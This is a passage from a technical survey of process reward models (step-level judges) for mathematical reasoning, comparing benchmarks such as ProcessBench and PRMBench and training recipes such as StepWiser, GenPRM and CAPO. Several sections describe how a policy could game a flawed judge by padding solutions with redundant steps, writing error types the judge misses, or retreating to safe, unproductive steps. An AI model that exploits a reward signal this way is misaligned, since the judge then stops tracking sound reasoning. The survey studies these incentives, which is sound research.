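A judge that follows the reasoning should usually give its lowest score to the step that contains the error. Four open judges from outside the Qwen team gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, much more often than Qwen's own judges did. The Qwen team attributes this to choosing judges by how well they pick the best of several solutions, which mainly requires recognising right answers.

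Rollout labels probably contribute as well. At the last step there is nothing left to continue, so the label only records whether the answer is right. Consistent with this, the team found that the last step's score ranked whole solutions best for judges trained on rollout labels. Multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one worked better for judges trained on human or model-written labels.

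This drift matters most in solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. An outcome reward already discourages wrong answers, so a step judge can add the most on these solutions. ProcessBench contains 521 of them. Open judges from teams other than Qwen found the wrong step in at most 28% of them (averaged over the four problem sets), and the judge trained on PRM800K found it in 38%. Qwen's released judges found it in 54% and 58%, well below their overall scores.

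### Which errors judges miss

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) records what kind of error a step contains, which ProcessBench does not. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to include errors of a chosen type. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels, and the judge has to assess every step. Five volunteers checked 10% of the cases and found the changes correct in just over 92% of them. The score is a weighted average of how well the judge identifies wrong steps and correct ones, and random guessing scores 50.

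| What the solution contains | People | Average of 14 open scoring judges | Qwen's 72-billion judge | Gemini 2.0 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 80.2 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 68.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| A false statement | 84.8 | 61.5 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
| Steps that contradict each other | 85.0 | 58.1 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| A rule that does not apply here | 81.3 | 56.3 | 72.2 | 71.0 |
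| A false statement made confidently | 86.1 | 64.2 | 78.6 | 71.8 |
| A missing condition | 81.6 | 54.4 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| A subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 59.5 | 71.2 | 65.7 |
| No error, only a different method | 96.2 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 57.7 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

Judges recognised false statements much better than missing conditions, which leave no wrong sentence to find. On redundant steps, Qwen's judge did no better than guessing, partly because Song and colleagues count a redundant step as an error even when it is true. A judge trained to recognise correctness is right to accept a true step, but accepting redundant steps lets a policy earn reward by padding its reasoning.

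Many open judges also accept most steps, including most of the wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B, for example, correctly labelled 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o correctly labelled 82.9% and 58.2%. If used in training, a judge like ReasonEval-7B would rarely penalise correct steps but would leave most errors uncorrected.

Another limitation of PRMBench is that its solutions come from PRM800K, a popular training set. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore leaves judges trained on that set out of its PRMBench comparison.

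### Recent scores and the human limit

When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, the open judges that other teams had trained averaged between 27 and 42. GPT-4o scored 61.9 with only a prompt, and o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9. A month later, Qwen released judges that scored 73.5 and 78.3.

Scoring judges have improved little since then. In the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a Qwen judge from January 2025 was still the strongest overall, although the paper's own method beat it by 4.2% on MATH. Much of the recent work aims to make labels easier to obtain rather than to raise the top score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a judge trained without step labels that beat a prompted language model by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual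 Information* (2026) reports an average of only 27.7 for a judge trained on ordinary rollout labels. A judge trained on labels for progress, as proposed by Setlur and colleagues, reached 36.6.

The best of these trained judges is still well below the 91 or so estimated for a single expert. Prompted reasoning models are much closer. The 87.9 for o1-mini is about three points below the estimate and almost certainly out of date, because OpenAI and others have released far stronger reasoning models since 2024. A judge could score above the estimate, since it can match the majority more often than a typical member of the group does. But at this level, a few extra points could come from doubtful labels as easily as from better judgement. PRMBench left more room for improvement in early 2025, when the best model scored 15 points below people.

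Differences in what counts as an error also limit the scores. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a judge that learned from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench's annotators accept a true but unjustified step as long as the solution remains valid. Across three successive versions of the judge, the number of verdicts that placed the error earlier than the human label rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* attributes most of the judge's shortfall on ProcessBench to its stricter standard, but nobody has checked those early verdicts by hand.

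Harder problems are better for testing stronger judges, but human labels for them are more expensive. *Hard2Verify* (2025) covers open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics. Most of its annotators had advanced graduate training, and their first annotations went through three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours.

### Outside mathematics

Step labels are scarcer in other fields, and the available results are weaker. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions for *LSR-Ben*, covering problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. When their three annotators disagreed, each saw the others' reasons and had two chances to revise. About 15% of all solutions were discarded. All three annotators ultimately agreed on 72% to 92% of the rest, depending on the subject. These figures are not comparable with those for ProcessBench, whose annotators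 did not revise their labels in this way.

Sun and colleagues tested 22 models, including Gemini 3, and found that both trained judges and prompted language models were markedly worse at detecting errors here than in mathematics. The trained judges tended to miss errors, and the prompted models tended to report nonexistent ones. Nearly all the trained judges had been trained only on mathematics, so their difficulty is unsurprising.

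Two other teams checked their own automatic labels. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), on training models to write software tests, reviewers checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, about 10%. They started from the existing labels, which tends to raise agreement. For *PRO-Step* (2026), on models that search for documents before answering, researchers labelled 50 solutions themselves and agreed with the labelling model on 84% of the steps.

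*PRO-Step* also includes an audit by a stronger language model, with agreement measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, the only steps judged on whether they added new and useful information. The last figure is uncertain because reasoning steps made up just 10% of the audit, but it is still a reason for caution about contribution labels.

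### What chance correction does

Raw agreement can be misleading when one verdict is very common. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression and give its reasons. The Court's test has four steps, such as whether the interference had a basis in law. Three senior law students recorded whether each step was present in the model's reasoning. The students agreed with each other 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14.

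The formula for kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the students would agree if each answered at random but said "present" and "missing" as often as they actually did. They said "present" about 98% of the time, so two of them would agree about 96.5% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was about half a percentage point higher, out of a possible 3.5 points, so their chance-corrected agreement was 0.14.

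Raina and colleagues call the low kappa an artefact of these lopsided verdicts, and the students did rarely contradict one another. But the published figures imply that only 13 of the 720 individual verdicts were "missing", and that the students never all agreed that a step was missing. The 97% is therefore no evidence that the students could reliably recognise a missing step, which is the ability that matters for checking a judge.

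The students also rated how thorough each step was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement was again close to chance (0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), though 87% of the ratings were within one point of each other. Three language models agreed with each other more, with an alpha of 0.41, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share a rating pattern of their own and cannot replace human raters. Noise in the students' ratings explains part of the weak correlation, since an average of three such ratings would correlate at only about 0.5 even with a perfect measure of quality.

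*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of decisions made under written rules such as contracts and policies, has lower raw agreement but more informative labels. It uses a language model to extract the claims in each response and a program to compare them with the required grounds. When people reviewed 360 of the resulting labels, they agreed with 84.2%, and alpha was 0.687. These two numbers imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so agreement was much less likely to occur by chance than it was among the law students.

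Unlike the labels in ProcessBench, those in *RGDT-Bench* record whether a whole response states every ground that the decision requires, so a response can fail even if each of its steps is correct. Existing judges could hardly detect such omissions. Given one complete and one incomplete response, both with the right decision, the best of 17 judges ranked the complete one higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that Zhao and colleagues trained on their own labels reached 69%.

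### Why agreement is not enough for training

People label steps for correctness, not contribution, so a judge could match every ProcessBench label and still give the same verdict to a decisive step and a trivial one. The Qwen comparison also shows that a judge who is better at choosing solutions can be worse at finding errors. The judge trained on Qwen's rollout labels was better than the one trained on human labels at choosing among finished solutions, but much worse at finding errors. However, the differences in choosing were small, and none of the four judges beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

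Song and colleagues found almost no relation between seven judges' PRMBench scores and their success at choosing the best of eight solutions (a rank correlation of −0.05). The judges' success rates differed by less than three percentage points, so the weak correlation may mean only that the best-of-eight test cannot separate them. Neither test involves training a policy.

The solutions in these benchmarks also differ from those a judge scores while a policy is being trained. ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, while Xiong and colleagues counted more than 150 per solution for models that reason at length. None of the benchmark solutions come from a policy trained to get high scores from the judge under test. PRM800K comes closest, because OpenAI selected wrong solutions that its judge had scored highly, but the model that wrote them was never trained on the judge's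 rewards.

Suppose a judge always misses one type of false step, and that type is the first error in 1% of a benchmark's faulty solutions. This lowers the judge's accuracy on the faulty solutions by one percentage point. But a policy trained on the judge's rewards can learn to write that type of step much more often, because the judge rewards it every time.

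## Experiments on judges that write out their reasoning

Judges that write an analysis before each verdict usually score higher on ProcessBench than judges that return only a number. The two kinds of judge also tend to differ in their starting models, labels and training, so the higher scores alone don't show that the writing helps. The most useful experiments remove one component and keep the rest unchanged. Xiong and colleagues at Meta ran several such experiments on their judge, StepWiser.

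### The StepWiser recipe

The policy first learns to divide its own solutions into chunks, starting a new chunk when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving for a variable to checking the answer. These chunks reduced the work of labelling and improved the judge. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters scored 36.2 when trained on them, compared with 31.0 when trained on text split at blank lines.

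For the labels, Xiong and colleagues chose 40,000 problems that the policy sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They estimated the step value after each chunk from 16 continuations, which is the labelling that took about 14 days for the 7-billion-parameter policy. They then tried three rules for turning these estimates into labels:

- Any success: the label is positive if at least one of the 16 continuations reaches the right answer.
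- Ratio: the label is positive if the value after the step is more than 0.7 times the value before it.
- Combined: the label is positive if Q + 0.8A is above zero. Q is the value after the step, and A is the change in success for a prover with four attempts, as Setlur and colleagues proposed.

(The thresholds are those for the larger model.) Applied to the examples used earlier, with exact step values in the last two columns, the rules give these labels:

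| Step | Value before and after | Any success | Ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the mask problem | 0.80, 0.80 | positive | positive | positive |
| Adds 3 and 2 instead of multiplying | 0.80, 0.10 | positive 81% of the time | negative | negative |
| Argues for 20 digits, repaired later | 0.60, 0.45 | positive | positive | positive |
| "2 days in a day" | 0.90, nearly 1 | positive | positive | positive |

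Xiong and colleagues wanted the ratio and combined rules to reward progress. They criticized the any-success rule because it gives the same label to a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. But with these thresholds, the other two rules also label both steps positive. The chance of success has to fall from 60% to 42% before the ratio rule labels a step negative, and to about 24% before the combined rule does. The rules therefore detect steps that seriously damage a solution, but a step can pass without making any progress.

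Positive labels outnumbered negative ones, making up 70.2% of labels for the smaller model under the any-success rule, so a judge could earn a high reward by approving nearly everything. Xiong and colleagues discarded positive examples until the two classes were equal in size.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The judge writes four analyses of the same step, each ending in a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label and 0 otherwise. If all four verdicts agree, the group provides no training signal. In early runs this happened so often that learning stalled after about 200 updates. The team fixed this by letting each update raise a token's probability further than usual. The full run of 800 updates took about five days on eight A100 GPUs.

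### Which part does the work

To test the written analysis, the team trained a judge to give its verdict immediately, with the same labels, balancing and reinforcement learning. To test reinforcement learning, they instead fine-tuned the model on a fixed set of analyses whose verdicts matched the labels. The scoring baseline had neither written analysis nor reinforcement learning. All the judges in this table learned from ratio labels:

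| Version | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| Without written analysis | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Without balanced data | not reported | 47.9 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 23.1 | not reported |
| Scoring baseline | 24.1 | 35.7 |

(Another table in the same paper gives the larger baseline 38.7.)

The written analysis added 12.6 points for the larger model but only 1.9 for the smaller one. The smaller gain could be noise, since the scores come without error bars. Nearly all of the smaller judge's improvement came from reinforcement learning, and without it the judge that wrote analyses did slightly worse than the one that only scored. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the starting model's ability to reason, since an analysis can't help much if the model writing it can't do the mathematics.

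The judge lost 12.6 points without written analysis and the same amount without balancing, but it failed in different ways. Averaged over the four problem sets, the full judge named the right step in 59% of faulty solutions and passed 63% of faultless ones. Without written analysis, those figures were 40% and 62%. Almost all of this decline was in finding errors, although Xiong and colleagues describe it as general. Without balancing, the judge became lenient, finding only 36% of errors and passing 73% of faultless solutions.

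It makes sense that writing out its reasoning would mainly help a judge find errors. A judge can approve a plausible step without checking it, but finding a mistake may require redoing the calculation.

### A prompt about errors and labels about success

StepWiser prompts its judge to decide whether the new chunk contains "any explicit errors", but its labels record whether the policy can still succeed after the chunk. Under the prompt, the judge should reject the line claiming that there are two days in a day, yet all three labelling rules reward it for accepting that line. Conversely, when a sound step in a hard problem has a low estimated value, the judge can earn its reward by reporting an error that isn't there.

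ProcessBench tests only the question asked in the prompt, so StepWiser's score shows how well a judge trained to predict the policy's success can find the errors that people mark. The judge does well because real errors usually reduce the chance of success. Held-out rollout labels are a better test of whether its verdicts track progress. On those labels, the judge that wrote analyses was clearly more accurate than the scoring judge under the ratio and combined rules, but only slightly so under the any-success rule.

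The choice of rule mattered for the larger model, which scored 53.8 with any-success labels, 60.5 with ratio labels and 61.9 with combined labels. Xiong and colleagues report that the relative rules were consistently better, but the smaller model scored 36.1, 36.2 and 34.8 with the same three kinds of labels.

Using success as a label leads the judge to reject many faultless solutions to hard problems. On OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the 7-billion-parameter judge trained on ratio labels passed only about half of the faultless solutions, while a scoring judge of the same size trained on PRM800K passed about 87%. If a solution has eight steps and the judge's mistakes are independent, passing half of the faultless solutions means rejecting about 8% of sound steps. In training, the policy would lose reward for those steps.

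### Using the judge to guide a solution

StepWiser's judge can also check each chunk as the policy writes it, and the policy rewrites any rejected chunk, with up to five attempts. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the larger policy's accuracy from 73.3% to 79.0%. A scoring judge trained on the same labels raised it to 76.7%, so more than half of the gain came from having a step judge of either kind.

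The final solutions stayed at around 650 tokens. The policy discarded another 295 tokens per solution, and the judge's analyses added more. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative, a majority vote among complete solutions with the same amount of computing.

The team also used the judge to pick which of the policy's own correct solutions to fine-tune the policy on. The fine-tuned policy averaged 63.0% accuracy on two test sets, compared with 61.9% when the scoring judge picked the solutions and 60.9% when the choice depended only on the final answer.

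### Learning from a stronger model's analyses

StepWiser learns from analyses it writes itself. Three other teams had a larger model write the analyses, discarded those with wrong verdicts, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the rest.

Khalifa and colleagues needed the least data to train their judge, ThinkPRM. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, to check solutions from PRM800K. They kept an analysis only if every verdict matched the human step label and the analysis was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped once they had 1,000 analyses, which contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on these analyses took an hour and a half on one GPU.

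Part of the improvement came from the models finishing their judgments more often. With only a prompt, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave no usable verdict on more than half of the solutions. Fine-tuning reduced that share to below 3%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it reduced the share from between 13% and 19% to about 2%.

Khalifa and colleagues report that ThinkPRM scores 87.3 on OlympiadBench and 85.7 on Omni-MATH, but these scores appear to be for a single yes-or-no verdict on each whole solution. When ThinkPRM has to name the first wrong step, it scores 53.9 and 52.9 on the same sets and averages 59.1 across all four sets, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026). On Khalifa and colleagues' measure, ThinkPRM still beat a scoring judge built from the same model and trained on all 712,000 labels. It was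 also better at choosing solutions outside mathematics, by 8% on 86 physics questions and 4.5% on 200 programming problems, but that is an advantage of only about seven questions and nine problems.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of the same name on 7,500 problems without human step labels. They estimated each step's value using 32 to 128 continuations, with more for harder problems, and labelled a step positive if its value was at least 0.8 times that of the previous step. QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis of each step and a short program to check it. The team ran the program and gave QwQ-32B the output before it continued. They kept a solution only if QwQ-32B's verdicts matched the labels from the continuations on every step. This removed about half of the data and left 23,000 examples.

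Zhao and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data without the analyses and programs. It scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, while GenPRM scored 75.2 with the same number of parameters and one analysis per step. They attribute most of the improvement to better error detection, as in the StepWiser experiment. The programs contributed less than the prose. With eight analyses per step, a judge trained on prose alone scored 78.8, one trained on programs alone scored 69.6, and one trained on both scored 80.5.

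GenPRM also tests progress labels more cleanly, because it varied the threshold. Requiring a step to keep at least 0.8 times the previous value scored 75.2, requiring no loss scored 72.3, and accepting any success scored 73.2. Routine correct steps barely change the chance of success, so sampling noise alone pushes many of them below a threshold of 1.

She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, relied on human labels much more heavily. They had Llama-3.3-70B write four analyses for each PRM800K example and kept those whose verdict matched the human label, about 289,000 in all. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these scored 65.2. The team then paired analyses that led to right and wrong verdicts on the same step and trained the model to prefer the right ones, using 269,000 pairs. This raised the score to 70.4 without any new labels. A scoring judge trained on PRM800K scores 56.5.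 (She and colleagues print 58.5, but the four scores they list average 56.5.)

The higher score came with more false alarms. The scoring judge found 42% of errors and passed 90% of faultless solutions. After fine-tuning, R-PRM found 54% and passed 83%, and after training on pairs it found 65% and passed 77%. The ProcessBench score still rose because a large gap between the two rates lowers it, and the gap narrowed. A developer who mainly wants to avoid penalising sound steps might still prefer the scoring judge.

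PRMBench contains solutions with specific kinds of error. On missing conditions, R-PRM scored 61.2 and the scoring judge scored 52.9. On circular reasoning, R-PRM scored 58.2 and the scoring judge scored 47.8. R-PRM scored only 52.2 on redundant steps, barely better than guessing, so written reasoning does not remove the incentive to pad a solution.

| Judge | Starting model | Writer of the analyses | Labels that filter or reward them | Training data | ProcessBench score |
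|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepWiser | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | the judge itself | rollouts | solutions to 40,000 problems | 61.9, or 64.1 with 8 analyses |
| ThinkPRM | R1-Distill, 14 billion | QwQ-32B-Preview | people | 1,000 analyses | 59.1 |
| GenPRM | R1-Distill, 7 billion | QwQ-32B, with programs | rollouts | 23,000 solutions | 75.2, or 80.5 with 8 analyses |
| R-PRM | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Llama-3.3-70B | people | 289,000 analyses and 269,000 pairs | 70.4 with 10 analyses |

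The final scores are a poor guide to which recipe is best. The R1-Distill models, for example, had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek R1's output before anyone trained them as judges.

In the table, GenPRM and R-PRM scored higher than StepWiser, though both used fixed sets of analyses. This limits Xiong and colleagues' conclusion from StepWiser that fine-tuning on a fixed set is insufficient and that reinforcement learning is critical. In the StepWiser experiment, a weak model learned from its own filtered analyses, while GenPRM and R-PRM learned from much stronger models. Reinforcement learning may matter most when no stronger model is available to learn from.

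### What extra judging compute buys

A generative judge can check the same step several times and combine the verdicts. Using eight analyses per step instead of one raised the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM's score from 75.2 to 80.5, above the 77.6 that the 32-billion-parameter version scored with one analysis. The gain was larger on harder problems, from 2.3 points on GSM8K to 7.0 on Omni-MATH. R-PRM's score rose from 62.8 with two analyses to 67.6 with four. StepWiser gained only 1.3 to 2.2 points from eight analyses.

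Xiong and colleagues suggest that voting helps less here because each verdict is binary, but that can't be the whole explanation, since GenPRM and R-PRM also give binary verdicts. A more likely cause is that StepWiser's analyses are too similar to each other. If each analysis is right 70% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, but voting changes nothing if the analyses all make the same mistakes. In early runs, reinforcement learning made StepWiser's verdicts so uniform that training stalled, and some of that uniformity may have remained.

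Khalifa and colleagues compared voting over separate analyses with prompting the judge to continue a single analysis, using a phrase such as "Let's verify again". With the same number of tokens, voting did only slightly better. When ThinkPRM chose among finished solutions, eight analyses were no better than four. The untrained version of the model became less accurate when it checked for longer than 16,000 tokens.

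These gains require a lot of compute during training. At ten analyses per step, the judge writes 80 analyses for an eight-step solution, and it has to do this for every rollout in every update.

### Learning to find errors from final answers

Fan and colleagues got the strongest recent result without using step labels. They trained a judge called TIPS on 3,200 solutions labeled only as right or wrong overall. The judge writes an analysis, a verdict on every step, and a prediction of whether the solution is right. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct, regardless of its step verdicts, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to all the text it wrote.

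A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 60.3 on ProcessBench with only a prompt and 85.2 after this training. A version of the same model that doesn't reason at length went from 63.8 to 77.7. Scoring judges built from that second version did far worse than both trained models. The best one trained on answer labels scored 45.3, despite learning from 197,000 solutions. The best one trained on rollout labels scored 61.7, slightly below what the second version scored with only a prompt.

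In the same comparison, GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 as prompted judges, while o1-mini, from 2024, led with 87.9. So a newer model is not necessarily a better step judge when it is only prompted. The prompt format can also make a large difference. When Khalifa and colleagues tried three formats with QwQ-32B-Preview, its score on Omni-MATH ranged from 36.6 to 69.0.

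TIPS also weakens a second conclusion from StepWiser by showing that answer labels can be enough to train a judge. Xiong and colleagues argued that step labels teach a judge much more than answer labels do, because StepWiser beat RL Tango, a judge trained on answers alone, by 61.9 to 43.9. The starting model in TIPS was already good at long reasoning, which may explain why the results differ.

Fan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why this works. They prove a lower bound on how much the analysis reveals about the correctness of the steps:

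information about the steps ≥ H(before) − H(mistakes) − H(after)

Here H(before) is the judge's uncertainty about the outcome before it writes anything, H(mistakes) grows with the judge's error rate, and H(after) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew which steps were correct. Suppose the judge initially gives a solution even odds of being right (1 bit of uncertainty) and ends up wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and that knowing which steps were correct would leave 0.2 bits. The analysis must then contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

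This guarantee is weak because it doesn't require the judge to locate the error. If a solution fails exactly when one of its steps is wrong, an analysis that only states "the answer is wrong" contains all the information needed to satisfy the bound. The judge could reach that verdict by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, while finding the first error in an eight-step solution can take up to 3.2 bits, because there are nine possibilities (any of the eight steps, or no error). The evidence that TIPS learned to locate errors is its ProcessBench score, not the theorem.

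The reward is also unhelpful when a wrong step leads to a right answer. In the mask solution, the judge can still flag the line about two days in a day, because its step verdicts are separate from its prediction, but the reward gives it no incentive to do so. The link between steps and outcomes is even weaker for agents that search for information or use tools. On a benchmark of such tasks, the judge correctly located the first error in 49.1% of solutions, up only from 43.7%.

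### Is the analysis the reason for the verdict?

A written analysis is supposed to let people check why a judge rejected a step, but it can do this only if the verdict depends on the analysis. These training methods reward or keep any analysis that ends in the right verdict, and none of them directly rewards a sound one. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious analyses probably survive their filter.

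One of StepWiser's published examples contains such a mismatch. In the problem, Cindy's math and science books weigh 2 pounds each, and the solution adds an unsupported claim that she has two of each. The next chunk correctly states that her English book weighs 3 pounds. The judge is right to rate this chunk "Positive", but its analysis lists the two math books and two science books among the facts given in the problem. In an example from Khalifa and colleagues, an untrained reasoning model questions several steps of a faulty geometry solution but accepts the solution anyway, partly on the grounds that the answer might be right.

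Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing whether the verdict depends on the written analysis. They made the finished GenPRM skip the analysis but still let it write and run its checking programs. With eight attempts per step, its score fell from 80.5 to 66.5. A judge trained on programs alone scored 69.6, so GenPRM had come to rely on the analysis. But the test doesn't show that the verdict follows from what the analysis states. GenPRM also wasn't trained to skip the analysis, which could explain part of the drop.

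There is some evidence that the content of a judge's written reasoning is useful. Zhao and colleagues had two policies revise their solutions using GenPRM's analyses of the steps it had rejected. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 49.8% after one revision, compared with 46.8% when the analyses came from the model GenPRM was trained from. Some of this gain may come from the analyses showing which steps to reconsider, rather than from their explanations.

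A more direct test would be to edit the judge's analysis and leave the step unchanged. For example, a researcher could replace "3 × 2 = 6, so the line is correct" with a claim that the product is 5, let the judge continue from there, and count how often its verdict changes.

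## Training experiments: whether a fixed judge's credit improves the policy

The most direct test of a step judge is to train two copies of a policy, one on final answers alone and one with the judge's credit added, and compare them on new problems. The experiments below use a fixed judge, whose weights stay the same while the policy learns. Xie and colleagues' CAPO method is a good starting point because its credit is simple enough to work out by hand.

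### How CAPO turns flagged steps into advantages

CAPO's judge is a general-purpose chat model that has not been trained to judge. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judges the Qwen policies, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct judges the Llama policies. The judge receives the problem, a reference solution and a rollout with numbered steps, then lists the numbers of the wrong steps. In the main experiments, it critiques each rollout four times. Under majority voting, a step counts as wrong if at least two of the four critiques flag it.

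Each token's reward is 2 if the final answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus 1 if the token is in a step flagged as wrong. CAPO computes each token's advantage by subtracting the mean of all the token rewards for the problem and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes two rollouts of 40 tokens each. The first reaches the right answer and has 10 tokens in flagged steps. The second reaches a wrong answer and has 20. The mean token reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 1.22.

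| Tokens | Number | Reward | Advantage in CAPO | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound steps | 30 | 2 | +1.13 | +1 |
| Right answer, flagged steps | 10 | 1 | +0.31 | +1 |
| Wrong answer, sound steps | 20 | 0 | −0.51 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, flagged steps | 20 | −1 | −1.33 | −1 |

Here the judge changes the size of each token's update but not its direction, so training still reinforces the flawed step in the correct solution and discourages the sound steps in the incorrect one.

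Whether training encourages or discourages a step depends on how often the policy succeeds. If p is the share of tokens in right solutions and f is the share in flagged steps, the mean reward is 2p − f. Training discourages a flawed step in a right solution only when the mean reward exceeds 1, which requires p to be above 55% if a tenth of all tokens are flagged. It encourages a sound step in a wrong solution only when the mean reward is below 0, which requires nearly every rollout to fail.

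The judge matters most when all the rollouts have the same outcome, because GRPO then gets no signal. If every rollout fails and the judge flags half the tokens, CAPO gives the flagged tokens −1 and the rest +1. If every rollout succeeds and the judge flags a quarter of the tokens, CAPO gives the flagged tokens −1.73 and the rest +0.58.

The published prompt may make flagged steps rare in correct solutions, because it tells the judge to look for wrong steps only after deciding that the solution is incorrect. In the team's example of a correct solution, the judge lists no wrong steps and gives the solution's correctness as the reason. A judge that follows this prompt could easily pass the mask solution, despite its "2 days in a day", since 12 matches the reference. The team doesn't report the share of correct solutions in which the judge flagged any step. If the judge rarely did so, CAPO mainly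 spared sound steps in incorrect solutions and did little about correct answers that the policy reached by bad reasoning.

### Results on four policies

CAPO trained four policies and tested them on competition mathematics. The table gives mean accuracy over three test sets for the two smallest policies. For the two larger ones, the mean also includes AIME24, an exam with 30 problems.

| Policy | Supervised fine-tuning only | GRPO | GRPO, with a model also judging the answer | CAPO, majority vote | CAPO, unanimous vote |
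|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion parameters | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 29.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | 18.4 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 23.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.8 | 33.7 |

CAPO beat GRPO on all four policies under both voting rules. With majority voting, the gain ranged from 0.5 points for the smallest policy to 3.6 for the largest. The unanimous vote did better on the two smallest policies and the majority vote on the two largest. The team suggests that weak policies need the more reliable penalties of a unanimous vote, while strong ones need freedom to explore different valid solutions, which a unanimous vote would limit. The explanation for strong policies is hard to follow, because a unanimous vote never penalises more steps than a majority vote. The pattern could also be chance, since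 there are only four policies and the gaps are one or two points.

The largest gain is 3.6 points, and half of it comes from AIME24, where majority-vote CAPO scored 10.8% and GRPO scored 3.6%, a difference of about two problems. Without AIME24, the gain is 2.4 points and comes from MATH500 and OlympiadBench, because the two methods tied at 34.1% on AMC23. The team trained the unanimous-vote version again in a second experiment with the same kind of judge and reference solutions, and it scored 4.2% on AIME24, compared with 7.1% in the first. The paper's standard deviations are mostly below one point, but they cover three evaluation runs, so they may understate how much separate training runs differ.

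On three test sets outside mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter policy did no better with CAPO (40.8%) than with GRPO (41.0%). The paper reports an overall mean of 37.0% for CAPO and 34.5% for GRPO, but the seven scores behind those figures average 37.4% and 35.4%, so the overall gain is 2.0 points rather than 2.5. The smallest Llama policy improved outside mathematics, from 18.3% to 21.8% with the unanimous vote, but nearly all of that gain came from one multiple-choice science test.

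GRPO is also a weak baseline. It failed to improve either Qwen policy after supervised fine-tuning on 860,000 solutions. One possible reason is the learning rate, which for the 7-billion-parameter policy was 2 × 10⁻⁸, a fiftieth of the rate in the two other studies discussed below. Another is that GRPO got little signal from groups with uniform outcomes, while CAPO could still learn from them. Some training recipes keep only groups with mixed outcomes, and comparing CAPO with one of them would show how much of its gain comes from having more usable groups.

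Penalties from 0.1 to 2 gave similar results, but a penalty of 5 did worse. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the team kept the reward for a right answer at 2 and varied the penalty for a flagged step. Averaging the three mathematics scores in the paper gives 29.3% for a penalty of 0.1, 30.2% for 1, 29.5% for 2 and 26.2% for 5. (The printed averages are lower and don't match the individual scores.) The first three averages are above GRPO's 28.8%.

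The penalty of 5 clearly did harm. Under it, a flawed step in a correct solution gets a reward of −3, while a sound step in a failed solution gets 0, so the policy gets more reward by writing safe steps that never solve the problem. This is the setting where responses grew longer and filled up with easy, correct steps.

### How accurate CAPO's judge was

The case for step credit assumes that the judge flags the right steps. The appendix of the CAPO paper discusses the judge's reliability but doesn't measure it. Xie and colleagues argue that the judge is much more capable than the policy, and that a reference solution makes its task easier because it only has to find where the policy's solution diverges from the reference. Both points are reasonable, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored only 61.2 on ProcessBench without a reference, and removing the reference in training hurt the 7-billion-parameter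 policy only slightly. Its mathematics mean fell from 33.1% to 32.4%, and its overall mean from 38.0% to 37.9%.

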